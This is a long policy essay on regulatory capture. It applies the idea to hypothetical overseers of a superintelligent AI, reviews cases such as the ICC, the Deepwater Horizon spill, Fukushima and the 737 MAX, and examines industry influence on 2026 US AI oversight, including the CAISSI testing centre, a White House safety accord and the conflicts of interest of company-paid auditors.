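The firms' experts might also define "safe" to mean that a laboratory meets the industry's containment standard. The overseers could then truthfully call the laboratory's work safe even though a single leak would start a pandemic. Such a definition could influence hundreds of later rulings, and few people outside the profession would notice it.

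Other groups could exaggerate dangers in the same way. The EPA tends to attract people who care about the environment, and some critics say that environmental groups have captured it. A body set up to prevent catastrophes would probably attract people who worry about them. These people might feel closer to a movement against all pathogen research than to the firms, and might accept an estimate of 30% without much scrutiny. A company that sold protective equipment would also gain from a long list of official threats.

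### Whether the guardian could be a neutral expert

Overseers with a superintelligent adviser might not need the firms' experts, which is a strong objection to the idea that information capture would work on them. The guardian could read the 60,000 pages almost at once and point out the weak claims. Less advanced AI already reduces the work of such reading, as Fan and Yao, and also Tran and colleagues, showed by using language models to process thousands of comments. The guardian could also replace the ten experts' guesses with a much better estimate.

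Someone would still have to choose what to ask the guardian. Suppose each of twelve laboratories has a 1-in-2,000 chance of starting an outbreak in any given year. The risk is 0.05% for one laboratory over one year and about 11% for all twelve over twenty years. The guardian would answer either question correctly, but the first answer sounds far more reassuring, and overseers who are friends of the firms might think the first question is the natural one to ask.

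The overseers would also have to settle definitions, such as whether "danger" includes terrorists copying published results or only accidental leaks. Even with a more accurate estimate, they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to count only dollars or give more weight to lives.

Tran and colleagues borrow two terms from Roger Pielke, who studies the role of science in politics. A "science arbiter" gives factual answers to policymakers' questions, while an "honest broker" widens the range of options they consider. A guardian that only answered its overseers' questions would be an arbiter. It would be more of a broker if it also raised questions they had not thought of and showed how its answer changed under different definitions. That would make it harder for the firms to control the agenda, but an obedient guardian would stop if the overseers told it to.

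Overseers might also ignore good advice that conflicted with their colleagues' beliefs. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. Kwak recounts that senior figures, including the Federal Reserve's vice chair, strongly criticised Rajan, and that the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. A superintelligent guardian's warning would be harder to dismiss than one economist's, especially if people other than the overseers and their colleagues could read it.

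## Agencies said to have been captured

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, commentators on both the left and right said that industry had captured the responsible regulators. Carpenter and Moss noticed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of these claims, most without thorough evidence. They compare the accusers to detectives who learn that a son quarrelled bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it is not enough to convict him.

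### What counts as proof

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, the accuser must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the interest group, and show that the group's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Accusers most often leave out the last part, because companies' efforts to sway regulators are hard to document. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists other reasons why a policy might suit an industry. For instance, officials may be representing voters who agree with the industry, or may have good grounds for treating some firms differently. The economist Roger Noll also warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

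Capture can also make regulation either more or less restrictive. Early writers on capture worried about regulators who kept new competitors out of an industry. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades is "corrosive capture", in which firms get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Of the cases below, those on railways and airlines are mainly about keeping competitors out, while those on oil, nuclear power and aircraft are about weak safety regulation.

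### Railways and the Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railway charges were excessive and discriminatory. Five years later the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish it. Olney wrote that the ICC satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that as it aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Many writers have since quoted this letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

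Olney was largely wrong for the next 25 years. Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) recounts that the ICC rejected the railways' first general request for higher rates in 1911 and granted little of what they asked for until 1918. This strictness may not have served the public either. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* summarises an argument by the writer Phillip Longman that the ICC's handling of that first request showed the limits of useful regulation.

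Huntington dates the change to about 1920. By then the railways had come to accept regulation, the farmers and merchants had lost interest, and the new presidents were less keen to restrain business. An agency with no political supporters risks losing its budget and powers, so the ICC turned to the railways, which praised it lavishly and defended it against reorganisation. In 1950 President Truman proposed similar reforms for six commissions, including the ICC. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the hearings on the ICC plan, and the Senate rejected it by 66 votes to 13. Four of the other five plans went through.

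In return, according to Huntington, the ICC helped the railways against their competitors. It acknowledged in 1932 that shippers were not asking for regulation of truckers' charges. The demand came mainly from the railways, which wanted minimum charges for trucks. The ICC endorsed regulation anyway, and Congress passed it in 1935 despite opposition from farm organisations. The ICC then let railways, but not truckers, offer special rates for very large loads.

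Ships and barges fared no better. Between 1930 and 1934 the railways asked for 136 exceptions to a pricing rule so they could compete with water transport. By April 1935 the ICC had granted 88 and refused 19. When barge operators complained about their own rates in the mid-1930s, the ICC took until 1948 to decide.

Huntington also compared freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 for 1913. By 1945 freight rates had reached 173.8 and wholesale prices only 151.6, and he called the gap the price of railway support. This is weaker evidence, because Congress had ordered the ICC in 1920 to set rates that would give the railways a fair return, and the higher rates may show that it was obeying the law. The gap had also closed by 1950, when freight rates stood at 229.5 and wholesale prices at 231.4. Huntington argued that this also supported his case, because regulated prices normally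 lag behind inflation.

The ICC's treatment of trucks and barges is a better test, because the law set a definite standard. In 1940 Congress called for "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation", and the ICC's decisions fell short of that. The railways' lobbying is also documented. But much of the evidence of unfairness comes from the truckers and barge operators, who stood to gain from the accusation. Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that those who fail to get what they want from a regulator are more likely to call the process captured.

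The railways therefore probably captured the ICC in its treatment of trucks and barges, but capture is unproven in its general rate decisions. The railways influenced the ICC mainly through political support, and the shift took more than 30 years. The warning signs included the railways' enthusiasm for their own regulator and the ICC's growing number of defeats in court. The Supreme Court upheld the ICC in about 93% of cases from 1936 to 1940 but only 74% from 1946 to 1950. Competitors complained about the problem for years and Huntington gathered the evidence, without any disaster to expose it.

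Huntington wanted Congress to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) as an independent agency and move its work to the Department of Commerce. Later, in *The ICC Re-Examined*, he noted that his critic Ernest Williams objected to putting the regulatory work there but did not defend the ICC's existence.

### Airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) comes closest of any American agency to meeting their standard. From 1938 it controlled the routes and fares of airlines that flew between states. It had no power over flights within a single state, so fares on those flights could be compared with the fares it controlled. In the mid-1970s, airlines flying only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as airlines the CAB regulated for similar distances. This is strong evidence that the Board's policy was costing passengers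 money.

The evidence that the airlines caused this policy is thinner. At Senate hearings in 1975 Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official in the Justice Department, argued that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the people they regulated. But the 1938 law required the Board to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and many officials of that era sincerely feared that unrestrained competition would ruin the airlines. The airlines also did not always feel well treated. Huntington cites the president of United Air Lines, who in 1948 envied how quickly the ICC raised railway rates.

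The Board's policy clearly harmed passengers, and capture is a likely explanation, but Carpenter and Moss are right to say that proof "remains elusive". The clearest warning sign was that the Board refused to admit any new major airline for nearly four decades. The airlines influenced the Board mostly through constant dealings over routes and fares. The Senate hearings brought the problem to wide attention, helped by cheap fares in California and Texas.

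### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP, killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved the drilling. A columnist in *The Wall Street Journal* called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP".

There had been many warning signs, including officials taking bribes and excessive gifts from companies they regulated. Jaffe and Olinger (2010) wrote in *The Denver Post* that the agency had a conflict of interest from its creation in 1982, because it both collected the government's drilling revenue and approved the permits that generated it. A former official told them it had been "a troubled agency in every administration".

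The political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubts that the bribery explains the agency's policy. In an example Wallach takes from Carrigan's research, the MMS was carrying out its mandate, with broad public support, when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of restricted Gulf waters to drilling. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the agency issued the permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. Chris Oynes, who had run the agency's Gulf office, confirmed much of this in an interview with *The New York Times*, though he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

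Others blame the agency's conflicting duties. Moss and Carpenter draw on Carrigan's work to argue that elected politicians had given it potentially incompatible aims. But Carrigan's own book, *Structured to Fail?* (2017), challenges the view that such duties caused the regulatory failures behind the oil spill, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. In a review of the book, the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that the MMS kept revenue collection and regulation apart. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) adds that the revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the regulatory staff mostly near the Gulf. This reduced the conflict between the two duties but made coordination somewhat harder.

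Carrigan's argument is convincing about how much drilling the agency allowed, but less convincing about how safely companies drilled. The revenue staff and the inspectors worked far apart, but the offshore division still both promoted and policed drilling. Public support for more oil production also did not imply support for weak safety rules. A presidential commission on the spill found that companies had resisted mandatory safety-management rules for much of the previous two decades.

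Bribery at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) is well documented. It is plausible that oil companies also captured its safety rules, but unproven that they captured its policy as a whole. The companies tried to influence the agency through gifts, friendships and objections to new rules, and they had allies in Congress. Some of the agency's problems dated from its founding, 28 years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion made it notorious.

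### Nuclear power in Japan

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

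The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found unusually direct evidence that the industry had tried to weaken safety rules. The power companies, through their trade federation, opposed and delayed new rules that might have interrupted their operations or weakened their position in lawsuits. In the early 1990s another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It decided they did not need to, and asked the companies to help write the justification.

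From 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a large tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but did not order it to do so. It is hard to think of a reasonable account of the public interest that would allow a regulator to ignore a known risk of a meltdown.

It is less clear how much of this to blame on the power companies. The government wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, and many officials believed that the plants were already safe. TEPCO also withheld information. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant's defences could withstand. NISA received that figure only four days before the disaster.

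Even so, this is the strongest of the five cases, and capture of the rules on tsunamis and power loss is close to proven. The companies had influence through lobbying, their greater expertise and the jobs they gave to retired officials, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2002 TEPCO admitted falsifying safety records, which was a serious warning. The meltdowns came almost two decades after the deal over power loss.

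### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on people outside the agency to help certify aircraft, because it cannot employ enough engineers to check every part itself. Under an arrangement Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose some of its own employees to check designs for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives and paid their salaries, while a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the system.

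The 737 MAX updated an old aircraft with larger engines, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A committee of the House of Representatives published its investigation in September 2020.

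The committee found that Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as a minor update. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the representatives working on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

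Part of this was deception. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. An agency that approves a dangerous design because a company lied to it may be too trusting, but the company has not captured it. Conflicting duties explain little here, because Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996.

Other findings look more like capture. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

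The manufacturers had also lobbied for the delegation system that made the FAA so dependent on them, and Congress expanded it in 2012 and 2018. But delegation does not by itself prove capture. When the first MAX crashed, American airlines had gone almost ten years without a fatal crash under much the same system.

Capture plausibly explains the managers' decisions and the laws on delegation, but deception and dependence better explain why the FAA approved the software. The problem became serious within about nine years of Boeing joining the new arrangement. It came to light only after two crashes, and China and several other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did.

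| Agency | Founded | When the trouble became visible | What exposed it | Verdict on capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | 1887 | After 1920 | Competitors and a scholar | Probable for trucks and barges |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | 1938 | Almost from the start | Senate hearings and cheaper unregulated fares | Likely, but cause unproven |
| Minerals Management Service | 1982 | Almost from the start | Oil spill | Plausible for safety rules only |
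| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | 2001 | Inherited from earlier regulators | Meltdowns | Close to proven for key safety rules |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 1958 | After 2009 | Two crashes | Plausible in part |

### Whether capture grows with age

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, that regulatory agencies tend to pass through four stages:

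1. *Gestation.* Public anger at an industry builds, often for decades, until the legislature creates a regulator.
2. *Youth.* The new agency is zealous but inexperienced, and its mandate is vague. The industry fights it in court, while many of the agency's supporters assume that they have already won and lose interest.
3. *Maturity.* The agency settles into routine. It relies on precedent, avoids conflict and comes to see the industry's health as its own responsibility.
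4. *Old age.* Work piles up, the quality of the staff declines, and the agency mainly protects the existing industry. A scandal or crisis may eventually start the cycle again.

The ICC fits this pattern well, but it is not an independent test of the theory, because Bernstein developed his ideas partly from the ICC's history. Carpenter and Moss note that Olney's letter was core evidence for him.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort 1999) offers a possible mechanism, in which capture comes from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. Laffont and Tirole assumed that an interest group loses some money in passing favours to officials, an extra cost they called λ. Martimort derives this cost from the repeated dealings. The long-run outcome depends on how much the firm, the agency and their political superiors care about the future, what each of them knows, and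 the rules under which the agency works.

A much simpler calculation than Martimort's can show how capture might grow gradually. The twelve biotechnology firms have $12 billion at stake in the pathogen exemption, so the most they can deliver to the overseers is $12 billion divided by 1 + λ. Suppose λ starts at 11 and falls by one each year as the firms and overseers learn to trust each other.

| Years of dealings | λ | Most the firms can deliver |
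|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | $1 billion |
| 6 | 5 | $2 billion |
| 8 | 3 | $3 billion |
| 10 | 1 | $6 billion |

If the founders fixed the overseers' reward for honesty at $2 billion, it would match the firms' best offer for the first six years and fall short from the seventh. Capture would seem sudden, although the trust that made it possible had grown steadily. Bringing in new overseers might return λ to 11, unless they also trusted the firms to keep their promises because of the firms' reputation.

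The evidence that real agencies follow such a path is weak. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, tested Bernstein's theory on eight agencies over their entire histories. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, and they became neither more rigid nor more captured. Weingast (1978) compared several theories of regulation with the budgets Congress gave agencies. He found that groups other than the regulated producers influenced the budgets and took this as evidence against the life cycle, though he called his results tentative.

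Some of the cases above do not fit the life cycle either, because the agencies had problems from the start. The Civil Aeronautics Board was already protecting existing airlines when it began, and the MMS was created with conflicting duties. NISA was only ten years old when the tsunami struck, but it had inherited much older relationships with the power companies. Recruiting staff from existing agencies might have the same effect on the overseers of a guardian.

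Old agencies can also reform. In the 1970s, when Bernstein's theory would have put the ICC deep in old age, critics accused it and the Civil Aeronautics Board of serving the industries they regulated. Wallach, drawing on work by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, recounts that the leaders of these agencies came to accept the criticism and began to dismantle their own restrictions. Congress followed, and the industries put up surprisingly little resistance. That is hard to explain if the industries still controlled their regulators.

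The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which dates from 1906, became tougher on the tobacco industry in its ninth decade. During the 1990s it tried to regulate tobacco despite the companies' determined opposition, and in 2009 Congress gave it the power to do so. The largest company, Philip Morris, had by then lobbied for FDA regulation, so the law was not a simple defeat for the industry. Wallach suggests that Philip Morris may have expected strict rules to keep out new competitors.

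The same agency may have become more lenient towards other industries. According to Wallach, Carpenter thinks that the FDA's reliance on fees from drug companies has led to hurried and lax reviews. In an article on ProMarket, Carpenter also cites the FDA's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. An agency can evidently grow stricter with one industry and more lenient with another, so its age alone is a poor guide to how captured it is.

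Bernstein's theory is more useful as a list of things that may go wrong over time. Public attention fades, firms and officials get to know each other, and the agency needs new supporters. Each can make capture easier, but none has to happen at a particular age, and new leaders, a rival industry or a change in public opinion can reverse them.

### The cases nobody studies

The MMS, NISA and the FAA became famous examples of capture because of disasters, so they are a poor guide to how common it is or to which warning signs matter.

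Suppose industry has captured 20 of 100 agencies. Over ten years, each captured agency has a 30% chance of a disaster and each of the others has a 5% chance. On average, 6 captured agencies and 4 uncaptured ones will have a disaster. If investigators look only at those ten, they will find capture in 60% of them, although the true rate across all 100 is 20%. If they also mistake friendly dealings with industry for capture, and two of the four uncaptured agencies have such dealings, they will find capture in 80%.

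The absence of scandal is weak evidence that an agency is sound. Fourteen of the 20 captured agencies have no disaster, so nobody investigates them. Some may still do undramatic damage, such as the higher fares that airline passengers paid for decades.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong or pervasive capture is "quite rare". They think many agencies have defences that scholars have overlooked because they work quietly. That may be true, but their view is based on a limited set of mostly American agencies, and nobody has a reliable count of unnoticed failures.

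In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting, a decision that became a famous example of alleged capture. The economist Thomas Hazlett and others described it as a favour to existing radio stations, which wanted to keep competitors off the air. The historian David Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker found in the records that radio engineers feared interference from new channels, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

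Disagreement over policy will keep producing accusations of capture. Coglianese observes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Carpenter proposes in his ProMarket article that the government reduce the guesswork by setting clear criteria and routinely measuring agencies against them. This would mean examining agencies before anything had gone wrong, but he admits that suitable examiners are hard to find. Courts are not well equipped to measure an industry's influence, government inspectors may already have too much to do, and universities increasingly depend on money from corporations and the government.

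## Influence on the officials who oversee AI now

Several governments already employ officials to test AI models and advise on the risks. These officials are the closest existing counterpart to a guardian's overseers, although they have no superintelligence to direct and can rarely give companies orders. The evidence about them is thinner than that on Fukushima or the 737 MAX because it comes from interviews and news reports instead of inquiries that could demand documents. It shows a good deal of influence, which is not enough to prove capture.

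### Seventeen interviews about AI companies

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to learn how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a current congressional staffer, one was with a former staffer, and the rest were with researchers, grantmakers and staff at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can sway policymakers and asked which mattered most in AI.

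| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding university research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as outdated |
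| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal guide to AI risk |

These figures measure how often experts thought a channel important, not how often it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer's list may have prompted people to name more channels than they would have otherwise. The order is still informative. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss and in what terms, came up in nearly every interview. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information, which fits Tran and colleagues' later finding that businesses were not overwhelming American agencies with technical evidence.

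Companies set the agenda by holding workshops for policymakers on which harms AI might cause and by publishing their own safety policies, which some experts feared would become the starting point for any law. They also preferred to argue about engineering details, which they know better than anyone else. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

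Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules, or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, rules that would burden the businesses using AI models but not the developers, and industry self-regulation. Only three discussed the classic worry that large companies might use regulation to keep out competitors. None thought companies were trying to influence which bodies would regulate AI or how those bodies would be set up.

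Most interviewees also said that American policy on general-purpose AI had not been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. There was not yet much to capture, because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI when the interviews took place. Wei and colleagues warn against treating their results as a forecast, since companies may behave differently once rules exist.

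### Lobbyists, job moves and election money

Lobbying records give a rough idea of the imbalance. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Europe, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023.

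Such figures measure effort, and an official who meets six company lobbyists and one critic may still agree with the critic. Companies also want different things, but trade associations can hide this because the largest members often have the most control over what an association says. One expert called the appearance of industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, since governments tend to defer to it. The congressional staffer reported that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

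Election money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed what it called "misguided regulatory policy", and oppose candidates on the other side. One expert said that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. As with the visible hiring in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of the revolving door, every politician could see the offer and nobody had to make a private deal. A trade association also spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI, which puts pressure on politicians through their voters.

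Some former officials have moved to AI companies. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. O had been known in government as a critic of the technology industry, so his case looks more like the use of connections and knowledge after leaving office than leniency while in it. Emery and Faccio found such connections and knowledge to be valuable to American contractors.

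The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to matter more once rules were in force. One predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible specialists were independent of the industry and willing to stay out of it after leaving government. Companies had also begun paying for technical staff in congressional offices. These staff may improve the law, but the former staffer thought they also made the strictest regulation less likely.

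Private standards bodies are another target, especially in Europe, where the AI Act relies on technical standards to define many of its requirements. Serving on a standards committee takes time and specialised staff, and companies have more of both than charities or universities. One of the European experts worried that companies' influence on these committees could help them capture the standards. Another suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work. Neither claim proves capture, but a committee can weaken the law without legislators voting to change it.

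### A testing centre without a director

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a small division of the US Commerce Department that tests the most advanced models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

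The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. Сизов (2026), citing *The Washington Post* in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, writes that officials reportedly pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) notes in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director.

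The centre has also stopped publishing reports on what leading models can do, reportedly because the administration told it to in June. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) links the change to national security. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The White House then became more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that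 the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If it did so at companies' request, this would be indirect capture, because the companies would have influenced the officials' political superiors. No published evidence shows such a request. Other observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

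Political control explains these events better than industry capture does. The administration appointed both directors and removed one, reportedly stopped the reports, and tightened its supervision of the testing centre. An elected government is entitled to choose who runs its testing centre, even if it chooses badly. The administration reportedly removed Burns for having worked at an AI company, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI companies were choosing their overseers. The removal could still have suited Anthropic's competitors, but nothing suggests that they arranged it.

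OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had meanwhile asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may have been partly self-interested, since a respected federal tester could reassure customers or make stricter laws seem unnecessary. But it is hard to reconcile with a united industry campaign to deprive the centre of resources.

Ending the public reports does not help every company either. In Laffont and Tirole's theory, only those whom the evidence would hurt have a reason to pay to keep it secret. A company whose model did badly in the tests would gain from secrecy, while one whose model did well would lose free publicity. National security is also a plausible motive for ending the reports, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. The public no longer sees the test results, so it cannot tell these motives apart.

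Some of the centre's trouble may come from neglect rather than capture or control. But a neglected centre is easier to capture, because it has few specialists and depends on companies for access to their models. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the centre voluntarily. Officials who rely on voluntary sharing have a reason not to offend the companies.

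### Eighteen days in June

The American government can act against a leading AI company when it chooses. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos and Fable. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Сизов describes the order as unexplained and says the department lifted it after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

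A regulator captured by the AI industry would be unlikely to ban one of the industry's most prominent companies from selling its main products. But the ban gave one official the power to decide when the company could resume sales, with no published standard for the decision. That gave the company a strong reason to seek the official's favor, and its competitors a reason to lobby for a longer ban. There is no sign that either happened. The June order is closer to the decisions a guardian's overseers would make than anything CAISSI does, because it was binding and largely secret, and a great deal of money depended on it.

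CAISSI was not at the centre of that dispute, nor was it among the agencies listed in Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity programme the White House announced in July. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the government's new process for advanced AI remained confidential. The structure of regulation, which the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had not worried about, had changed the most by late 2026.

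### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

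Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The administration then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report incidents. At a meeting on 3 December it agreed dates with the six signatories (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

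| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check whether the company is keeping its promises |

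The five commitments remain voluntary. They don't specify who may act as an auditor, what the auditor must publish, or when the audit must be finished.

Companies that keep the accord's promises will face more outside checking than before, and the accord did not replace a stricter federal law. It is still a form of self-regulation, one of the outcomes that Wei and colleagues' experts had feared. Showing capture would require evidence that the companies talked the government out of imposing something better for the public. The companies plainly had access, since their leaders met the president on the day of the signing. But not all of them sounded content with self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

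### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Under the accord, an auditor will depend on the company it audits for its income. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different one next time. It can presumably also negotiate what the auditor will examine. Field experiments with pollution auditors suggest that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one AI company. The company is 90% likely to renew the contract after a favourable report, but only 50% likely after an unfavourable one, so an unfavourable report lowers the auditor's expected profit next year by $0.8 million. If the auditor hides a danger and somebody later exposes it, the auditor loses $10 million through damage to its reputation. Hiding the danger therefore pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 8%. The chance may well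 be lower than that if the auditor's working papers stay secret.

The problem is worse because there are only six signatories. An auditor that loses a contract with one of them has at most five other potential clients, and they may know why it lost the contract. The companies don't have to make threats, because auditors can see which of their competitors the companies keep hiring.

Companies normally pay their own auditors, and this does not make every audit worthless. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the auditing profession has spent decades developing standards of competence and independence for audits of finances, cybersecurity and privacy. The accord has no equivalent standards and does not define independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm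 that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Another example is an audit that leaves out the main risks, so that customers mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and outside review of their work. These are sensible proposals, but Desai runs an assessment firm that already sells accredited AI audits and would probably meet such standards more easily than a newcomer. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from within the same trade, openly argues that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals. Stigler would have recognised the argument about rivals as a request for control of entry, but a credible market may still protect the public.

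Private bodies have begun to fill gaps in AI oversight. The American accountants' professional association and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Repeating the tests helps address the risk that a system may change after an audit, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest that can arise when a company pays its own auditor.

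Two years before the accord, some of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that AI auditors were independent enough. One noted that auditors attended and spoke at the same events as people from the companies. Even an auditor who isn't swayed by the fee could come to share the companies' view of which risks are worth testing for.

### Accusations from several sides

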